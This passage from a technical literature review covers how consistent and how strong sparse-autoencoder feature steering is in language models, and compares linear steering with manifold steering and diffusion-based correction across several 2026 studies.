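This ray concentration is 1 if the feature pushes the logits in the same direction every time. A low value can have several causes. Suppose there are 64 texts, and the effect points one way in half of them and exactly the opposite way in the rest. The score is then −0.02, although all the effects lie on one line. If the two halves are perpendicular instead, the score is 0.49. The method therefore tests for several shapes in order and assigns the first one that fits:

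- Ray: the concentration is at least 0.80, equivalent to an angle of about 37 degrees between effects.
- Axis: the effects lie close to one line, with at least 15% on each side.
- Mixture: the effects form two to four groups, each with a fairly consistent direction.
- Low-dimensional span: a flat space of two, three, four or eight dimensions holds at least 90% of the variation.
- Variation around an average: the effects share an average direction, and their deviations from it lie mostly in two to four dimensions.

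A cloud that passes none of these tests is usually labelled diffuse if it spreads over many dimensions and undefined if it fits no description.

### Facts and operations

Hoang and colleagues compared features tied to facts with features tied to operations such as copying. For facts, they took the features that a trained mask selected for RAVEL's questions about which country a city is in. For operations, they took features active on at least 90% of the examples in a task. They used four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt: repeating a word that followed an earlier random sequence, matching trigger words to labels, applying rules about invented categories, and translating words.

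The table gives the share of features in each class, excluding features with too few usable texts. The last column combines the three autoencoders and counts a feature once for each task it was selected for.

| Shape of the cloud | Facts, ReLU | Facts, TopK | Facts, Matryoshka | Operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | 0.1% | 1.2% | 0.3% | 1.3% |
| Axis | 0.2% | 0% | 0.1% | 0% |
| Mixture | 0% | 0.9% | 0.1% | 0% |
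| Low-dimensional span | 10.3% | 21.9% | 20.7% | 1.3% |
| Variation around an average | 3.6% | 14.1% | 9.4% | 0% |
| Diffuse | 24.1% | 24.0% | 26.0% | 31.0% |
| Undefined | 61.7% | 37.8% | 43.4% | 66.5% |
| Number of features | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 | 239 |

Rays are rare in both groups. The main difference is that 14% to 36% of the fact features have some low-dimensional structure, while almost none of the operation features do. The lack of structure makes sense for copying, because a feature that helps copy "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another has to raise different logits each time.

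The operation features still matter to the model. Hoang and colleagues removed all the selected features for a task at once, this time adding back the reconstruction error, and tested the model on examples it had answered correctly. For comparison, they removed random features that were active about as often and as strongly. These are the results for the TopK autoencoder:

| Task | Features removed | Accuracy without them | Accuracy without random features |
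|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 5 | 65.1% | 95.7% |
| Matching words to labels | 9 | 18.4% | 93.6% |
| Applying invented rules | 22 | 47.1% | 95.7% |
| Translating | 14 | 72.9% | 98.2% |

Effects were smaller with the ReLU autoencoder, where removing the five copying features lowered accuracy by only 4.3 points. With the Matryoshka autoencoder, removing 20 features reduced accuracy on invented rules to 17.9%. There are therefore three separate questions about a feature: what it detects, whether it matters to the model's answer, and whether it pushes the output in one consistent direction. A label describes only what the feature detects, while steering with a fixed vector depends on whether its effect is consistent.

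The evidence that fact and operation features differ is weaker than the evidence that rays are rare. A feature can be classified from as few as eight texts, and any eight directions fit in an eight-dimensional space, so a fact feature with only eight texts could pass the test for a low-dimensional span even if its effects were unrelated. Operation features rarely have this problem because they fire on nearly every example. The fact group is also very broad. For the ReLU autoencoder, the mask selected 12,900 features, about a fifth of the dictionary.

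The method may also understate how consistent effects are in practice. It compares logits across a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens and gives unlikely tokens the same weight as likely ones. If removing a feature always lowered the logit for "France" by 1 but also shifted every other logit randomly up or down by 0.01, the ray concentration would be only about 0.04. The method also scales each effect to length 1, so a text where removing the feature changes almost nothing counts as much as one where it changes the answer.

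Strengthening a feature can also have a different effect from removing it. *Many Are My Names* (2026) points out that removal can understate a feature's role if other features carry the same concept, so it steers in both directions instead. Repeating Hoang and colleagues' analysis with feature directions added would show whether strengthening a feature has a more consistent effect than removing it.

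### Steering vectors from other sources

Steering vectors made without sparse autoencoders can also have unstable effects. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and Lynch, 2024) found that difference-in-means vectors often carry over to new prompts, but for several concepts they fail after reasonable changes in wording. Success depended more on the dataset than on the model.

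In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested steering vectors made by averaging activation differences, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions. Steering made the intended answer less likely on about a third of the questions, ranging from 3% to 50% across datasets. It was more reliable when the activation differences pointed in similar directions. In a later thesis, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) concluded that a straight line is often too simple to represent the behaviour. This is plausible, but the differences could also disagree because a dataset mixes several behaviours. In *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026) instead attribute cases where steering has the opposite of its intended effect to a small part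 of the vector that lies along directions to which the output is unusually sensitive.

### How much push a feature needs

Features also differ in how strongly one must push them to get a given effect. Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Steer*, measured this for refusals. They gave each model 100 prompts on safety-related subjects, added a feature's decoder direction at strengths from 0.25 to 20, and recorded the lowest strength that raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points:

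$$\alpha^* = \min\{\alpha : R(\alpha) - R(0) \ge 0.10\}$$

They then tested whether the dictionary alone could predict this strength. Their main predictor was neighbour density, the average cosine similarity between a feature's decoder direction and the 50 most similar directions in the dictionary. A negative correlation in the table means that features with higher neighbour density tended to need less strength. The table gives rank correlations and includes only features that reached the threshold.

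| Model and layer | Dictionary size | Features that reached the threshold | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 88 of 100 | −0.288 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 20 | 65,536 | 89 of 100 | −0.435 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 22 | 16,384 | 73 of 100 | −0.512 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 20 | 16,384 | 73 of 75 | −0.546 |
| Gemma 2 9B, layer 36 | 16,384 | 54 of 100 | −0.327 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 15 | 131,072 | 300 of 300 | −0.188 |
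| Llama 3.1 8B, layer 23 | 131,072 | 300 of 300 | −0.220 |
| Qwen3 8B, layer 18 | 32,768 | 98 of 113 | about 0.01 |

Even the strongest correlation is useful only for ranking features. Khan and colleagues also tried to predict the required strength itself from neighbour density and two other measures, but these explained almost none of the variance on held-out features (2.5% in the Gemma 2 9B layer with the strongest correlation). Part of the reason is that they tested only eight strengths, and most features of Gemma 2 2B reached the threshold at 2, 3 or 5.

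The refusal measure was also weak. A program counted an answer as a refusal if it contained phrases such as "I cannot", and it found only 57.5% of the refusals that an independent judge identified. Khan and colleagues argue that, because of these missed refusals, the true correlation is stronger than the one they report. That would follow if the misses were random, but the program agreed with the judge much less often at high strengths, where the text tended to become incoherent, so it is unclear whether the true correlation is stronger or weaker.

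Cosine similarity may explain why crowding matters. If two decoder directions of length 1 have a cosine of $c$, adding $\alpha$ times one of them also moves the activation by $\alpha c$ along the other. For example, steering at a strength of 5 moves the activation by 1 along a neighbour with a cosine of 0.2. If many neighbours also promote refusal, a lower strength may be enough to cause it. However, the language model does not use the autoencoder, so the neighbours have no effect of their own and are only a sign that the model reads related information from nearby directions.

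Khan and colleagues found some support for this explanation. In one test, the neighbours of easy-to-steer features were about 3.4 times as closely aligned with a refusal direction as the neighbours of hard-to-steer features. But they defined the refusal direction as the average of the features they were testing, so features near the middle of that group would tend to have well-aligned neighbours anyway.

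The same overlap could increase side effects. For a small push, Duan approximates the change in a later feature $j$ as

$$\Delta u_j \approx \alpha\,\nabla \phi_j \cdot d$$

where $d$ is the decoder direction and $\nabla\phi_j$ is the direction to which feature $j$ is most sensitive. A decoder direction that overlaps with many such sensitive directions will disturb many later features. This is likely in a crowded part of the dictionary. If features tile a curve, for instance, strengthening the one for Tuesday may also strengthen the ones for Monday and Wednesday. But crowded features may also need less push, so their side effects need not be larger for the same intended effect. Khan and colleagues did not measure off-target effects.

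Duan's results suggest that no single property of a feature predicts its behaviour in every model. He measured stability as the average absolute cosine between a feature's effect in each context and its average effect. He predicted stability and side effects from the decoder directions, the feature's activations and its direct influence on the logits. Crowding was the best predictor in GPT-2 small but not in the other three models. In GPT-2 small, features that his method rated as clean were more stable and had fewer side effects. In Pythia 70M, they were clearly more stable, but there was no clear reduction in side effects. In Llama 3.1 8B, they had fewer side effects but were not more stable.

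### One feature at several strengths

The kind of effect a feature has can also change as the steering strength increases. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, argue that testing a feature alone at one typical strength is not enough to confirm its label. They vary the strength and compare single features with combinations of features and with random directions.

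One of their features for Qwen3 1.7B fires on disclaimers such as "I don't have personal thoughts or emotions". They asked the model questions about its identity and generated 96 answers at each strength:

| Steering strength | −1000 | −500 | 0 | 500 | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers with a disclaimer | 3.1% | 72.9% | 87.5% | 34.4% | 0% |

Strengthening the disclaimer feature reduced the number of disclaimers. At a steering strength of 500, the model wrote about contemplation and introspection. Most of this text was repetitive, and only 12 of the 96 answers passed a check for repeated phrases and varied vocabulary, compared with 89 without steering. The usual check for broken text, which looks for very short answers and immediate repetition, found no problems at this strength. Similar damage may therefore have gone unnoticed in some reports of successful steering.

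A cleaner example comes from Gemma 2 2B, where suppressing a disclaimer feature at −200 reduced disclaimers from 97% to 61% and raised the share of answers written in a collective "we" voice from 6% to 100%. Nearly 89% of the answers passed the stricter check. The feature's label was enough to predict the drop in disclaimers but not the change in voice.

Such changes may be uncommon. A feature for humans and art made philosophical words more frequent as its strength increased, apart from a small drop at the highest setting. When the researchers screened 50 Qwen features with a rule fixed in advance, they found no other clear switch. The rule also missed the original Qwen disclaimer feature, because its steered text was too unusual for the unsteered model. They note that Qwen's text was already breaking down at the strengths that changed its style, so the screen could have missed other cases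 too.

Suppressing features together produced a different kind of damage. Suppressing any one of three features (philosophy, disclaimers or wonder) at −500 left instructions for soup or changing a tyre intact. Suppressing all three at −500 sometimes kept the format of a recipe but filled it with meaningless codes. A strict search found these codes in 7 of 72 answers, compared with 6 of 2,400 when random directions changed the activation by a similar amount. Five other sets of three features produced none in 360 answers, though they damaged the text in other ways. The direction of the change therefore affects both the kind and the amount of damage.

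Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the three features are jointly necessary for writing grounded text, but their intervention does not quite show this. Subtracting a fixed amount of a direction can push the activation far in the opposite direction instead of just removing the feature, even on tokens where the feature was inactive. Setting the three features to zero would better test whether the model needs them.

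### Choosing features before steering

Many methods steer with a combination of features. They usually score each feature by how differently it fires on examples with and without the desired quality, then keep the highest-scoring ones. Liu, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection*, found that adding more features often stopped helping or made steering less successful. They suspect feature splitting is the cause, because only some of the features that share a concept get high scores.

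The method starts with high-scoring features and adds some of their closest neighbours by cosine similarity, giving less weight to less similar ones. Tests covered four existing scores and three tasks: choosing between conflicting sources of knowledge, changing sentiment and reducing toxicity. On Llama 2 7B and Gemma 2 2B, the average success rate rose in all 24 comparisons, by between 0.02 and 4.5 percentage points and by 1.4 on average, while fluency hardly changed. Similarity seems to help, because in one control on Gemma 2 2B, replacing the neighbours with random features from the same pool gave worse results than the original selection.

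Features with similar directions did not always have related labels. A feature for strong frustration or anger had neighbours for profanity and negative emotions, with cosine similarities of about 0.2, but a feature for medical test results had a neighbour for punctuation marks, with a similarity of 0.44. Labels can be wrong, but these examples suggest that someone choosing features by similarity should test what each one does.

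A feature can predict an output very well without affecting it. Suppose two numbers inside a model are always equal, but later layers use only the second. The first predicts the output as well as the second does, yet changing it alone has no effect. Features that activate together could mislead researchers in this way.

Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this point. Ordinary prompts show how the output changes only along the directions in which their activations vary. If an edit moves the activation outside those directions, observations alone generally cannot determine even whether the effect will be positive or negative. With access to the model's weights, researchers can instead estimate the effect from gradients:

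$$A = \mathbb{E}\big[\Delta(x)\cdot\nabla F(x)\big]$$

Here $F(x)$ is the log-probability of the answer given activation $x$, $\Delta(x)$ is the planned edit, and the average is over prompts. The gradient $\nabla F$ measures how sensitive this log-probability is to small changes in the activation, and computing it takes one backward pass per prompt.

Guo and colleagues compared this gradient estimate with linear probes on GPT-2, two Gemma 2 models and Llama 3.1 8B. For features with the largest probe coefficients, the probe overstated the effect of a small push by a factor of roughly 130 to 400, depending on the model. When removing a feature changed the answer's probability, the gradient correctly predicted the direction of the change in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for the probe. The probe scored below chance because it read only the final token. It predicted no effect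 for any feature that was inactive there, which counted as wrong if removing the feature from earlier tokens changed the answer.

The gradient also helped in choosing features. For every model and task, removing feature sets chosen by gradient changed the answer on new prompts more than removing sets chosen by correlation, rank tests or probe coefficients. Choosing by gradient also did better than a more elaborate importance score in three of the four models. These tests measured only the size of the effect on one answer, so the chosen features could still have large side effects.

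Gradient estimates of a feature's effect become less accurate as steering gets stronger. At a strength based on a feature's highest observed activation, the estimate still had the right sign for nearly every feature. At five times that strength, the error was more than half the size of the estimate for most features. The Golden Gate Bridge demonstration used ten times the maximum activation, so an estimate from the gradient at the starting point would probably have been inaccurate.

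## Interventions that follow the curve of the activations

When a concept's values lie on a curve, steering in a straight line from one value to another takes the activation off the curve. Manifold steering follows the curve, so the activation passes through the values in between. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed comparison of the two methods. Engels and colleagues had earlier edited activations by placing them at chosen angles on a circle. The 2026 paper goes further by also fitting a curve to the model's outputs.

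### One curve for activations and one for outputs

Wurgaft and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B simple addition questions whose answers are weekdays, months, letters or ages. For each question, they recorded the probability of each possible answer and the residual stream at the last token in layer 28 of 32.

They reduced the activations to 64 dimensions with principal component analysis and averaged those with the same correct answer to get a centroid for each answer. The centroid for Wednesday, for example, averages the activations from seven questions, including two days after Monday and three days after Sunday. They then fitted a cubic spline, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through every centroid. The curves for weekdays and months close into loops, while those for letters and ages stay open.

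The output curve starts from the model's probabilities. For weekdays, each output is a list of eight numbers, one for each day and one for all other tokens together. The researchers averaged the outputs for each correct answer, took square roots, and fitted another spline. Taking square roots lets them measure the difference between two outputs $p$ and $q$ as an ordinary distance, called the Hellinger distance:

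$$d_H(p,q) = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\,\big\lVert \sqrt p - \sqrt q \big\rVert$$

The distance between two outputs is 0 when they are identical and 1 when they have no answer in common. The weekday outputs also form a loop, because when the model answers Friday, most of the remaining probability goes to Thursday and Saturday.

Wurgaft and colleagues then compared distances along the output curve with distances between the same values in the activations, measured either along the activation curve or straight through the space:

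| Task | Correlation, along the activation curve | Correlation, straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| Months | 0.89 | 0.53 |
| Letters | 0.999 | 0.71 |
| Ages | 0.999 | 0.36 |

The low correlations for straight lines show how strongly some of these curves bend. The high correlations are less informative than they look, because distance along a curve is a sum of steps from one value to the next. Any two curves that put the values in the same order, with roughly even steps, will have highly correlated distances. If the steps on the two age curves varied independently by 30%, the correlation would still be about 0.99.

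### Steering along the two paths

Let $h_0$ and $h_1$ be the centroids for the starting and target values, and let $s(u)$ be the point on the activation curve at position $u$. The two paths, for $t$ from 0 to 1, are

$$\pi_{\text{linear}}(t) = (1-t)\,h_0 + t\,h_1, \qquad \pi_{\text{manifold}}(t) = s\big((1-t)\,u_0 + t\,u_1\big)$$

where $u_0$ and $u_1$ are the positions of the two centroids on the curve. Linear steering averages the activations themselves, while manifold steering averages their positions and then looks up the activation at that position. The researchers took 50 points along each path, put each one in place of the last token's activation, and let the model finish. They averaged the outputs over 16 questions and repeated this for up to 50 pairs of values per task.

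Manifold steering moved probability from each value to its neighbour, whereas linear steering often made it jump between distant values, which Wurgaft and colleagues call teleportation. Near the middle of linear steering's straight path, unrelated tokens together sometimes became more likely than any single value of the concept. The weekday demonstration in Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks* also shows linear steering shifting probability to tokens that are not weekdays.

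To measure how unnatural the outputs were, Wurgaft and colleagues compared each one with the nearest point on the output curve and added up the deviations over the path:

$$E = \sum_{k=1}^{50}\; \min_{q}\Big(-\log \sum_i \sqrt{p^{(k)}_i\, q_i}\Big)$$

Here $p^{(k)}$ is the output at step $k$, and $q$ ranges over the output curve. The inner sum is the overlap between the two outputs, which is 1 if they are identical. Dividing $E$ by 50 and undoing the logarithm gives a typical overlap per step, which is easier to interpret:

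| Task | Deviation, manifold | Deviation, linear | Overlap, manifold | Overlap, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 | 0.993 | 0.982 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 | 0.993 | 0.978 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 | 0.953 | 0.870 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 | 0.901 | 0.764 |

Manifold steering reduced the deviation by a factor of about 2.8 on average, but for weekdays both methods stayed fairly close to natural outputs. If the natural output put all its probability on one answer, an overlap of 0.982 for weekdays would mean that less than 4% had moved to other answers. Under the same assumption, an overlap of 0.764 for ages would mean that about 42% had moved, compared with 19% under manifold steering. Although the ratios are similar, the practical advantage is therefore much larger for ages than for weekdays.

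The measure also depends on the spline, because outputs on it count as natural. Between the centroids of two neighbouring days, the spline passes through outputs that split the probability between those days. An even split between Tuesday and Wednesday therefore counts as natural and one between Monday and Thursday does not, though neither is among the seven averages. This matters less for ages, because the gaps between the 91 centroids are small.

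### The straight line from Monday to Thursday

The idealised weekday circle shows why the straight path loses strength. If its radius is 1 and Monday is at 0 degrees, Thursday is at 154.3 degrees. The midpoint of the straight line is at 77.1 degrees, exactly between Tuesday and Wednesday, but its distance from the centre is only

$$\cos 77.1^\circ \approx 0.22$$

The straight path therefore points towards the right days in the right order, but weakly, and more weakly the further apart the start and end days are. Its midpoint is at 0.90 of the radius for neighbouring days and 0.62 for days two apart.

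Suppose the model scores each day of the week by multiplying the activation's component in that day's direction by 10. At Tuesday's point on the circle, Tuesday gets about 96% of the probability shared among the seven days. Halfway along the arc from Monday to Thursday, Tuesday and Wednesday together get 99.9%. Halfway along the straight line, they get 79%, and most of the rest goes to Monday and Thursday. Tuesday and Wednesday also score only 2 each on the line, compared with 9 on the arc, which divides their odds relative to any unaffected token by about 1,100. This could explain why tokens that are not days of the week appear near the middle of the line.

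Tuesday and Wednesday are also each the most likely day for only 14% of the straight path, compared with 33% of the arc. Since neither is skipped, a flat circle with this simple readout doesn't produce teleportation. At the other extreme, if every day had its own perpendicular direction, the straight line from Monday to Thursday would have no component in the Tuesday or Wednesday directions, and the probability would shift directly from Monday to Thursday. The observed jumps therefore suggest that the weekday centroids spread over more than two dimensions, or that later layers treat them as separate clusters.

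Following a fitted spline may not be necessary to avoid the weak midpoint. On a flat circle, rescaling each point on the straight line to the circle's radius puts it exactly on the arc. A chain of short straight lines through the intermediate centroids would also stay at least 0.90 of the radius from the centre. Wurgaft and colleagues did not compare their method with either alternative. Other researchers have developed methods that rotate activations, such as Angular Steering. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) lists it among methods that follow geodesics, the shortest paths in a curved geometry.

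### Endpoints, layers and labels

Both paths start and end at the same centroids, so manifold steering can only help between them. To make the model answer "Thursday", one can use the Thursday centroid directly. A curve is useful for values that have no examples, but this experiment did not test any, because every spline passes through all the centroids. A further test could leave out every second age, fit the curve to the rest, and check whether steering along it produces the missing ages.

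The choice of layer also makes the agreement between activations and outputs less surprising. Feucht and colleagues found that a circle for the answer appears at Llama's final token in layers 22 to 25. By layer 28, the model has presumably computed the answer and has only a few layers left to turn it into probabilities. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer to make sure that the geometry was complete. Their results therefore provide little evidence about how curves affect earlier reasoning.

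The methods also differ in that linear steering replaced the whole activation, while manifold steering replaced only its 64 principal components and kept the rest from the original prompt. This probably made no difference for weekdays, because the activations from 49 questions can vary in at most 48 dimensions, which the 64 components would cover. The activations from the 909 age questions can vary in many more, so keeping the rest of the activation may explain some of manifold steering's advantage for ages.

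All these experiments measure the probabilities of a single next token. They also require a label for every question and, for letters and ages, the correct order of the values. For weekdays and months, the researchers obtained the order from the angles of the centroids. *Riemannian-Manifold Steering* (2026) notes that the spline's smooth results depend on supervision, and tries to remove the need for labels. It does not claim that a true smooth manifold exists, since its data consist of separate clusters.

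Wurgaft and colleagues suggest that the mismatch between straight lines and curved representations causes the side effects and unreliability of linear steering in general. Their experiments support this for intermediate values of ordered concepts. They leave refusal, sycophancy and longer outputs to future work, and they did not use sparse autoencoder features. Steering with a feature usually adds a direction to whatever activation the text produces, whereas both methods here replace that activation with a point computed from averages.

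### Working back from outputs to activations

In another experiment, Wurgaft and colleagues chose 20 target outputs along the output curve and searched for a path of activations that would produce them. They started with the straight line between the two centroids and adjusted the path to reduce the difference between actual and target outputs. The search could change only the first 32 principal components.

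An $R^2$ measured how closely the path found by the search matched the activation curve, and it is 1 if every point on the path lies on the curve. For weekdays it was 0.77, compared with 0.42 for the straight line. The results were similar for months (0.75 and 0.32) and letters (0.78 and 0.23), but weaker for ages (0.47 and 0.24).

This is better evidence than the distance correlations, because the search used no information about the activation curve. But the match is only partial, and the $R^2$ doesn't measure movement in directions where the curve barely extends. For months, letters and ages, the search also included a small penalty that kept the activation's length close to a blend of the lengths at the two ends. This penalty alone could push a path outwards from the straight line. The weekday search didn't have it, so its result is the least confounded of the four.

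### Grids, uncertainty and a simulated car

A curve has one coordinate, so steering along it can change only one variable. To test two coordinates, Wurgaft and colleagues assigned arbitrary words to the points of a 5 by 5 grid. Each prompt was a random walk of 2,048 words, with each word adjacent to the previous one on the grid. The model learned from the prompt alone which words could come next.

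They fitted a smooth sheet through the average activations for the 25 points. Moving along one coordinate of the sheet shifted the predictions up or down the grid and barely changed their horizontal position, while moving along the other did the reverse. Linear steering again jumped between the endpoints. A 9 by 9 cylinder gave similar results. Separate control like this is desirable for steering without side effects. But the researchers created the two properties themselves, knew every point's coordinates, and showed the results mainly in plots for five prompts.

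Researchers found a second coordinate in Llama 3.1 70B's activations when the model adds a number to a weekday. The model is less certain of the answer when the number is larger. When they grouped the questions by the size of the number, from 1–5 up to 16–20, each group's activations formed a circle, and the circles lined up roughly as a cylinder. As the numbers grew, steering around their circles kept the days in order but spread the probability more widely.

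The researchers also tested a small network that predicts video frames of a car climbing a hill. Moving the activations in a straight line between two car positions blurred the car, while moving them along the curve moved the car smoothly. The numerical agreement between activations and behaviour is weak evidence here, because the researchers calculated the "behaviour" from the distances between an activation and points on the activation curve. The predicted frames are more convincing because the network itself produced them.

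### Interpolating between averages

In their centroid experiments, Bhalla and colleagues used an earlier layer, 19, and tracked the probabilities of words that describe a value instead of the value itself. For temperature, they continued the sentence with "which is" and tracked words from "freezing" to "burning". For age, they tracked "young", "middle", "old" and "elderly". The probabilities changed smoothly, which shows that the model can use position on the curve to choose a related word. This is closer to ordinary writing than repeating a number.

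They divided each range into 5 to 10 bins, averaged the activations in each bin, and moved in short straight steps from one average to the next. They did not report the effect of moving in a single straight line from the first average to the last, so the experiment doesn't show that the bends in the path were necessary.

The steered activations may not have been on the curve either. The procedure, as described, adds the difference between a bin's average and the overall average to the activation of a prompt that already has a value near the middle of the range. On a circle, this would shift the whole path by one radius. If the outputs still changed smoothly, the model can tolerate activations that are a fair distance from the curve.

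### Steering a probability distribution

Discrete values such as weekdays leave gaps that a spline has to fill. Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem in *The Shape of Beliefs* by using a concept they can vary as finely as they like. They gave Llama 3.2 1B long lists of whole numbers drawn from a normal distribution. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next number closely followed that distribution. With the standard deviation fixed at 100, the activations for means from 300 to 700 formed a smooth curve.

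The researchers then tried to move the model's predictions from a mean of 300 to a mean of 500. When they added half the difference between the average activations for 300 and 700, the predicted mean reached 500 but the spread became much too wide. Steering along a spline kept the spread close to 100. Linear steering had a clear off-target effect, since it was meant to leave the spread unchanged.

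The wider spread does not follow from averaging alone. If the rest of the model were a linear map to the logits, averaging two activations would average the log-probabilities. For exact normal distributions with means of 300 and 700, this gives

$$-\frac{(x-300)^2+(x-700)^2}{4\sigma^2} = -\frac{(x-500)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \text{constant}$$

which is a normal distribution with a mean of 500 and an unchanged standard deviation $\sigma$. The straight line would have worked perfectly. The failure must come from the parts of the model that are not linear, or from ways in which its predictions differ from an exact normal distribution, perhaps in the tails. Whether a straight path causes damage therefore depends on how later computation reads the activation, as well as on the shape of the curve.

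A wide spread of predictions can be natural for the model. When the numbers in a list switched from a mean of 300 to a mean of 700, the predicted mean adjusted quickly, but the predictions first became more spread out and took about 300 tokens to narrow again. The natural path therefore depends on the context. A spline through settled predictions follows a path where the predictions stay narrow at each value, but the model takes a different path when the context contains conflicting evidence.

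Sarfati and colleagues also trained linear probes for particular means. Each probe worked only near its own value, but they could predict the probe for a mean between two others by combining its neighbours. This supports a continuous curve, because the intermediate value played no part in the prediction. Steering with a single probe direction again widened the spread. Changing direction according to the whole family of probes kept the spread steady, but only for means between about 300 and 500. Sarfati and colleagues note that their results cover only numerical settings, because continuous quantities to vary are harder to find in ordinary language.

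### Pulling steered text back towards natural activations

Sarfati's method requires a known quantity, but most features have only a label. In *Learning a Generative Meta-Model of LLM Activations*, Luo, Feng and colleagues (2026) describe a method that works with any steering direction. They trained a diffusion model, the kind of network many image generators use, to produce realistic activations, and called it a Generative Latent Prior (GLP). They trained it on one billion residual stream activations from the language model's middle layer, collected on ordinary web text.

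During training, the researchers mixed each activation $z$ with random noise $\epsilon$,

$$z_t = (1-t)\,z + t\,\epsilon$$

and the network learned to predict $\epsilon - z$, the direction from the clean activation to the noise. Moving the other way removes the noise. To correct a steered activation, the program mixes it with noise at $t = 0.5$ and then removes the noise in about 20 small steps. The noise hides fine detail, which the network replaces with detail typical of natural activations. The steered concept is a larger change, so much of it should survive.

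Luo and colleagues tested this on 500 random features from the Llama Scope dictionary for Llama 3.1 8B. They steered with each feature at ten strengths, from 0.2 to 2 times the average length of an activation. As in AxBench, a language model judge rated the answers from 0 to 2 for how well they expressed the concept and from 0 to 2 for fluency. They plotted the average concept score against the average fluency score across the strengths, with and without the correction.

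Comparing concept scores at the same fluency is more useful than comparing them at a fixed strength, because removing noise can undo some of the steering, which would improve fluency just as gentler steering would. The corrected features had higher concept scores at the same fluency, so the improvement can't come only from weaker steering. In one example, steering with a feature for scientific testing methods made the model repeat a phrase about determining a method. With the correction, it wrote a readable sentence about official testing methods.

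The correction also improved steering vectors for sentiment and personality traits. In sentiment tests on Llama 3.2 1B, larger diffusion models with more training gave better results, and the correction helped most when the steering vector was at least as long as an average activation. This would be expected if long steering vectors push the activation outside its natural range.

The corrected text was often still poor. In one pair of settings that Luo and colleagues compare, the fluency score was 0.56 out of 2 without the correction and 0.65 with it. They also left out AxBench's rating for following the instruction. When asked to solve a cubic equation while steered with a feature for names and dates, the corrected model invented a history of the "supercomputer equation" that included years. This fits the feature's label better than the uncorrected answer, a list of lettered options, but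 it does not solve the equation.

Another drawback is the amount of computation required. The diffusion model for Llama 3.1 8B has 3.4 billion parameters and runs about 20 times for each corrected activation, so it takes roughly eight times as much computation as the language model. The test with features compared the correction only with uncorrected steering. It would be useful to also compare it with the measures that Eshraghi and colleagues used to reduce perplexity, which take much less computation.

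### Natural activations and the curve of one concept

Wurgaft and colleagues use "manifold" to mean a curve fitted to the values of one concept, such as the days of the week, where each position on the curve specifies a value. Luo and colleagues use it to mean the whole range of activations that ordinary text produces, for all concepts at once. Their diffusion model of this range has no coordinate for weekdays, so if it corrected the weak midpoint between Monday and Thursday, the result could be a typical activation for Tuesday, for Wednesday, or for text about something else.

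The improvement in fluency therefore supports the idea that unnatural activations cause some of the damage from steering, but it doesn't show that the concepts are curved. Even if every concept lay along a straight line, ordinary text would produce activations on only a limited stretch of that line, and strong steering would push them beyond it.

A model of natural activations could still help test theories about steering. Luo and colleagues suggest that such a model's error might identify unusual activations. If so, the error could provide the direct measurement that Xu and colleagues lacked when they tested their validity-decay model.

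### From single answers to free text

Results for single answers may not carry over to longer text. *How Far Can You Steer?* (2026) tested this for linear steering by applying vectors that worked on multiple-choice questions while the model wrote freely. For sycophancy, the average score rose from 1.35 with negative steering to 2.29 without steering and 2.77 with positive steering. For refusal, negative steering lowered the score from 2.62 to 2.25, but positive steering also lowered it slightly, to 2.51. For hallucination, both directions raised the score from 1.86 to about 2.08. Manifold steering might do better, but smooth probabilities for one token don't establish that.

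Several methods from 2026 apply curved geometry in settings closer to free-text generation, without using sparse autoencoders. *PersonaManifold* (2026) connects representations of similar personas and fits a smooth path through them. It then adds the direction of a point on that path to the residual stream. Because the original activation remains in the sum, the steered activation need not lie on the path. *Curveball Steering* (2026) uses a nonlinear version of principal component analysis, so the size and direction of the change depend on the starting activation. It does worse than linear steering in a few cases, and *MetaSteer* (2026) finds that some concepts produce straighter paths than others. A curved method is therefore unlikely to be best for every concept.

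Emotions are a useful test case because researchers can measure them in ordinary writing. *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a parabola-shaped curve with neutral text at its turning point. It includes an experiment with human raters on whether steering through the neutral point keeps text more coherent than going straight from one emotion to another. In *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) found that emotions form a circle in a plane whose axes are pleasantness and intensity. Steering along these straight axes steadily changed the emotional tone of generated text in three models. Linear steering can therefore work even when emotions are arranged in a circle, especially when the goal is to increase or decrease a quality rather than to reach a particular point on the circle.

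No published study appears to steer free text along a curve assembled from sparse autoencoder features. The necessary parts exist, since Gurnee and colleagues reconstructed the character-count curve from ten features. If $\bar f_i(z)$ is the average activation of feature $i$ when the concept has value $z$, one could move from $z_0$ to $z_1$ by

$$x' = x + \sum_{i \in G} \big(\bar f_i(z_1) - \bar f_i(z_0)\big)\, d_i$$

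where $G$ is the group of features that represents the curve. This would lower the features for the old value while raising those for the new one, whereas ordinary feature steering changes only one of them. It would be hardest where many redundant features share the curve, as Bhalla and colleagues found in Llama 3.1 8B, because omitting some of them from $G$ would leave part of the old value in place. A convincing test would compare this edit with a single feature and with a straight line between centroids, match the intended change in the text, and then measure fluency and off-target effects.

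## Autoencoders whose units are subspaces

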